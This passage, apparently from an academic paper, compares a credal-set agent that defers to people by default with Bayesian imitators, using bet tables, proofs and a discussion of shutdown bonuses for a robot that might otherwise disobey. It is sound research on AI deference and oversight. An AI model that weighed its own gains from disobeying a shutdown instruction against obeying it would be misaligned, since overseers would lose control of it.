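|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −4 to +14 | defers | acts |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | +11 to +14 | acts | acts |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −7 to −1 | defers | defers |

In the first row, the two agents have identical beliefs but behave in opposite ways, so the set of probabilities alone doesn't make an agent safe. The set doesn't distinguish asking people from any other option worth 0, so the preference for asking comes from the default.

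In the other two rows the default makes no difference, because every probability in the set favors the same choice. If the loss stays at $10, the default decides whenever the win is between $2.50 and $40 for the set from 0.2 to 0.8, but only between $2.50 and $4.29 for the set from 0.7 to 0.8. So an agent whose default is to defer will defer more often when its evidence is vague than when it is good.

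### Three Bayesians that imitate the cautious agent

The objector can reply that a precise Bayesian would defer too. Three obvious candidates do defer on the original offer, which was made to a credal agent whose probabilities for H range from 0.2 to 0.8 and whose default is to defer. The first gives H a probability of 0.2. The second gives it 0.5 and counts deferring as worth an extra $6. The third gives it 0.5 and counts losses triple. The table shows what each one does on four offers.

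| Offer | Credal agent | Prior of 0.2 | Prior of 0.5, bonus of $6 | Prior of 0.5, losses tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $20 if H is true, lose $10 if not | defers | defers | defers | defers |
| Win $20 if H is false, lose $10 if not | defers | **acts** | defers | defers |
| Win $200 if H is true, lose $100 if not | defers | defers | **acts** | defers |
| Win $20 if a fair coin lands heads, lose $10 if not | acts | acts | **defers** | **defers** |

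The Bayesian with the low prior is cautious about H only because it is confident that H is false, so it expects to gain $14 from the opposite bet and takes it. No other single prior reproduces the credal agent's two refusals either, because they follow the same pattern as declining both of Elga's bets. If offered both bets, the credal agent gives up a sure $10 by refusing them.

The fixed $6 bonus works for the first offer, since acting is worth only $5 at p = 0.5. If the stakes are ten times larger, acting is worth $50, so the Bayesian acts despite the bonus. The credal agent still defers, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which probabilities favor acting. The bonus also fails for a certain gain of $2, which the Bayesian would turn down in order to defer.

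Benavoli and colleagues face the same difficulty with shutdown instructions. A bonus for obeying must exceed the most the robot could gain by disobeying, which grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but the robot could no longer compare one task with another. They propose a *lexicographic* utility, in which obeying the instruction comes first and the value of the task matters only between options that are equally obedient. This suits a clear instruction that people have already given, but an agent that gave the same priority to asking people would never act alone.

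A bonus that grows with the stakes does better. Suppose it is 30% of the gap between the winning and losing payoffs, or $9 on the first offer. A Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.5 then takes a bet on or against H exactly when it would be worthwhile at a 0.2 probability of winning, so it matches the credal agent on all such bets. But the 30% is just the distance from 0.5 to either end of the range, and this Bayesian also defers on the fair coin.

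Tripling the losses handles both the opposite bet and the larger stakes. It fails on the coin, where the agent wins $20 or loses $10 at even odds. Acting is worth $5 under every probability in the credal set, but −$5 with losses tripled.

No other utility function for money would pass all the tests, even with a fixed bonus for deferring. To see this, raise the win on the first two offers from $20 to $21. The credal agent still defers on both, since the lowest expected gain is −$3.80. Let u be any utility function that rises with money, b the utility of deferring, and p the Bayesian's probability for H. Deferring on both offers requires

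p·u(21) + (1 − p)·u(−10) ≤ b and (1 − p)·u(21) + p·u(−10) ≤ b.

Adding these gives u(21) + u(−10) ≤ 2b. Acting on the coin requires u(20) + u(−10) ≥ 2b. Together they imply u(20) ≥ u(21), which contradicts the assumption that utility rises with money. The credal agent's choices, like the popular choices with Ellsberg's urn, depend on whether the odds are known.

### A utility that depends on the source of uncertainty

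The objector could also let the Bayesian care about where the uncertainty comes from. The Bayesian could then count a loss several times over if it depends on H, but only once if it depends on a fair coin.

This can match the credal agent exactly on every bet on or against H. Let the lowest odds on H in the set be a and the highest be b, where odds are p/(1 − p). Facing a bet that wins W or loses L, the credal agent acts on H when aW is greater than L, and acts against H when W is greater than bL. A Bayesian with odds c that counts losses m times over acts on H when cW is greater than mL, and against H when W is greater than cmL. The two agree on every such bet if

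c = √(ab) and m = √(b/a).

For the range from 0.2 to 0.8, the odds run from 1/4 to 4. The Bayesian needs a probability of 0.5 and must multiply losses by 4, so tripling them was not quite enough. For the range from 0.7 to 0.8, it needs a probability of about 0.75 and a multiplier of about 1.31. The Bayesian uses these two numbers in place of the ends of the range, and anyone who knows c and m can recover the range.

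The multiplier also has to change as the agent learns. Suppose H means that the next ball from an urn will be red. Each member of the credal set starts with a guess t between 0.2 and 0.8 and gives it as much weight as two observed balls. After eight draws, four of them red, that member's probability for red is (4 + 2t)/10, so the set now runs from 0.44 to 0.56. The credal agent acts on the $20 bet, because its lowest expected gain is $3.20. A Bayesian that still multiplied losses by 4 would defer. To match the credal agent, it must lower its multiplier to about 1.27.

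A precise Bayesian, however, responds to evidence by changing its probabilities, not its utility function. This agent counts a $10 loss as $40 before the draws and as about $12.73 afterwards. If it has a separate multiplier for each event and can adjust each one as evidence comes in, it can match the credal agent on every bet of this kind, whatever the set. But then calling it a precise Bayesian no longer distinguishes it from an agent with a credal set. A designer would need to know the range of probabilities for each event to build it.

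### What a designer gains from the set

Suppose a designer trains a system only on offers to act on H at ordinary stakes. The credal agent and all three imitators defer on these offers, so the designer can't tell which of them the system resembles. The differences appear later, when someone offers the opposite bet, the stakes rise or the odds are known. If the designer instead writes the credal agent's rule into the system, the range of probabilities and the default determine what the system does in those cases.

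A low prior could also cause trouble outside bets, for much the same reasons Thornley gives against instilling false beliefs. A designer who sets the probability of H at 0.2 to make a system cautious also makes it fairly confident that H is false, and the system will rely on that belief in its other plans.

This advantage depends on the system calculating with a set of probabilities. Training rewards behavior, and a neural network that learns to defer on a sample of cases might generalize like the credal agent or like the Bayesian that triples losses. Thornley treats preferences as just patterns of choice, because only the agent's behavior matters for shutdown. Neither his experiments nor the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues involve an agent with a credal set, so they provide no evidence about how such an agent would generalize.

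A Bayesian agent can also defer for a better reason than any of the three imitators. The example assumed that deferring is worth 0, as though people would do nothing when asked. If people know whether H is true, a Bayesian that gives H probability 0.5 expects $10 from asking and $5 from acting, so it asks. It also asks about the opposite bet and when the stakes are multiplied by ten. On the fair coin, people know no more than it does and would tell it to take the bet, so it acts without asking if asking costs anything. It passes all four tests with an ordinary utility function.

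It behaves differently from the credal agent when people are unreliable. Suppose people have probability r of judging correctly whether H is true, and approve the act exactly when they judge that it is. Acting alone then beats asking by 20p(1 − r) − 10(1 − p)r. The next table shows how reliable people must be before each agent asks them about the first offer.

| Range of p | Set, default "defer" | Bayesian at the midpoint | Set, default "act" |
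|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 82% | 86% | 89% |

With the wide set, the default moves the threshold from 33% to 89%, and the Bayesian's threshold falls in between. With the narrow set, the default hardly matters. The credal agent that defers by default therefore leaves more decisions to people than the Bayesian does, including some that people will often get wrong. If people are right 40% of the time, the Bayesian at 0.5 values asking at $1 and acting at $5. Whether the extra deference is worth the $4 difference depends on how much the designer trusts the agent's own probabilities, and doubt about those probabilities is the reason for wanting a person to check them.

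The set also has to include the probabilities that matter. If the real chance of H is 0.3, acting loses $1 on average. An agent that has probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 and defers by default avoids that loss. If its set mistakenly runs from 0.7 to 0.8, it acts, just as an overconfident Bayesian at 0.75 does. Widening the set protects against such mistakes but makes the agent less useful. With a range from 0 to 1, it would defer on every bet on H that could lose money.
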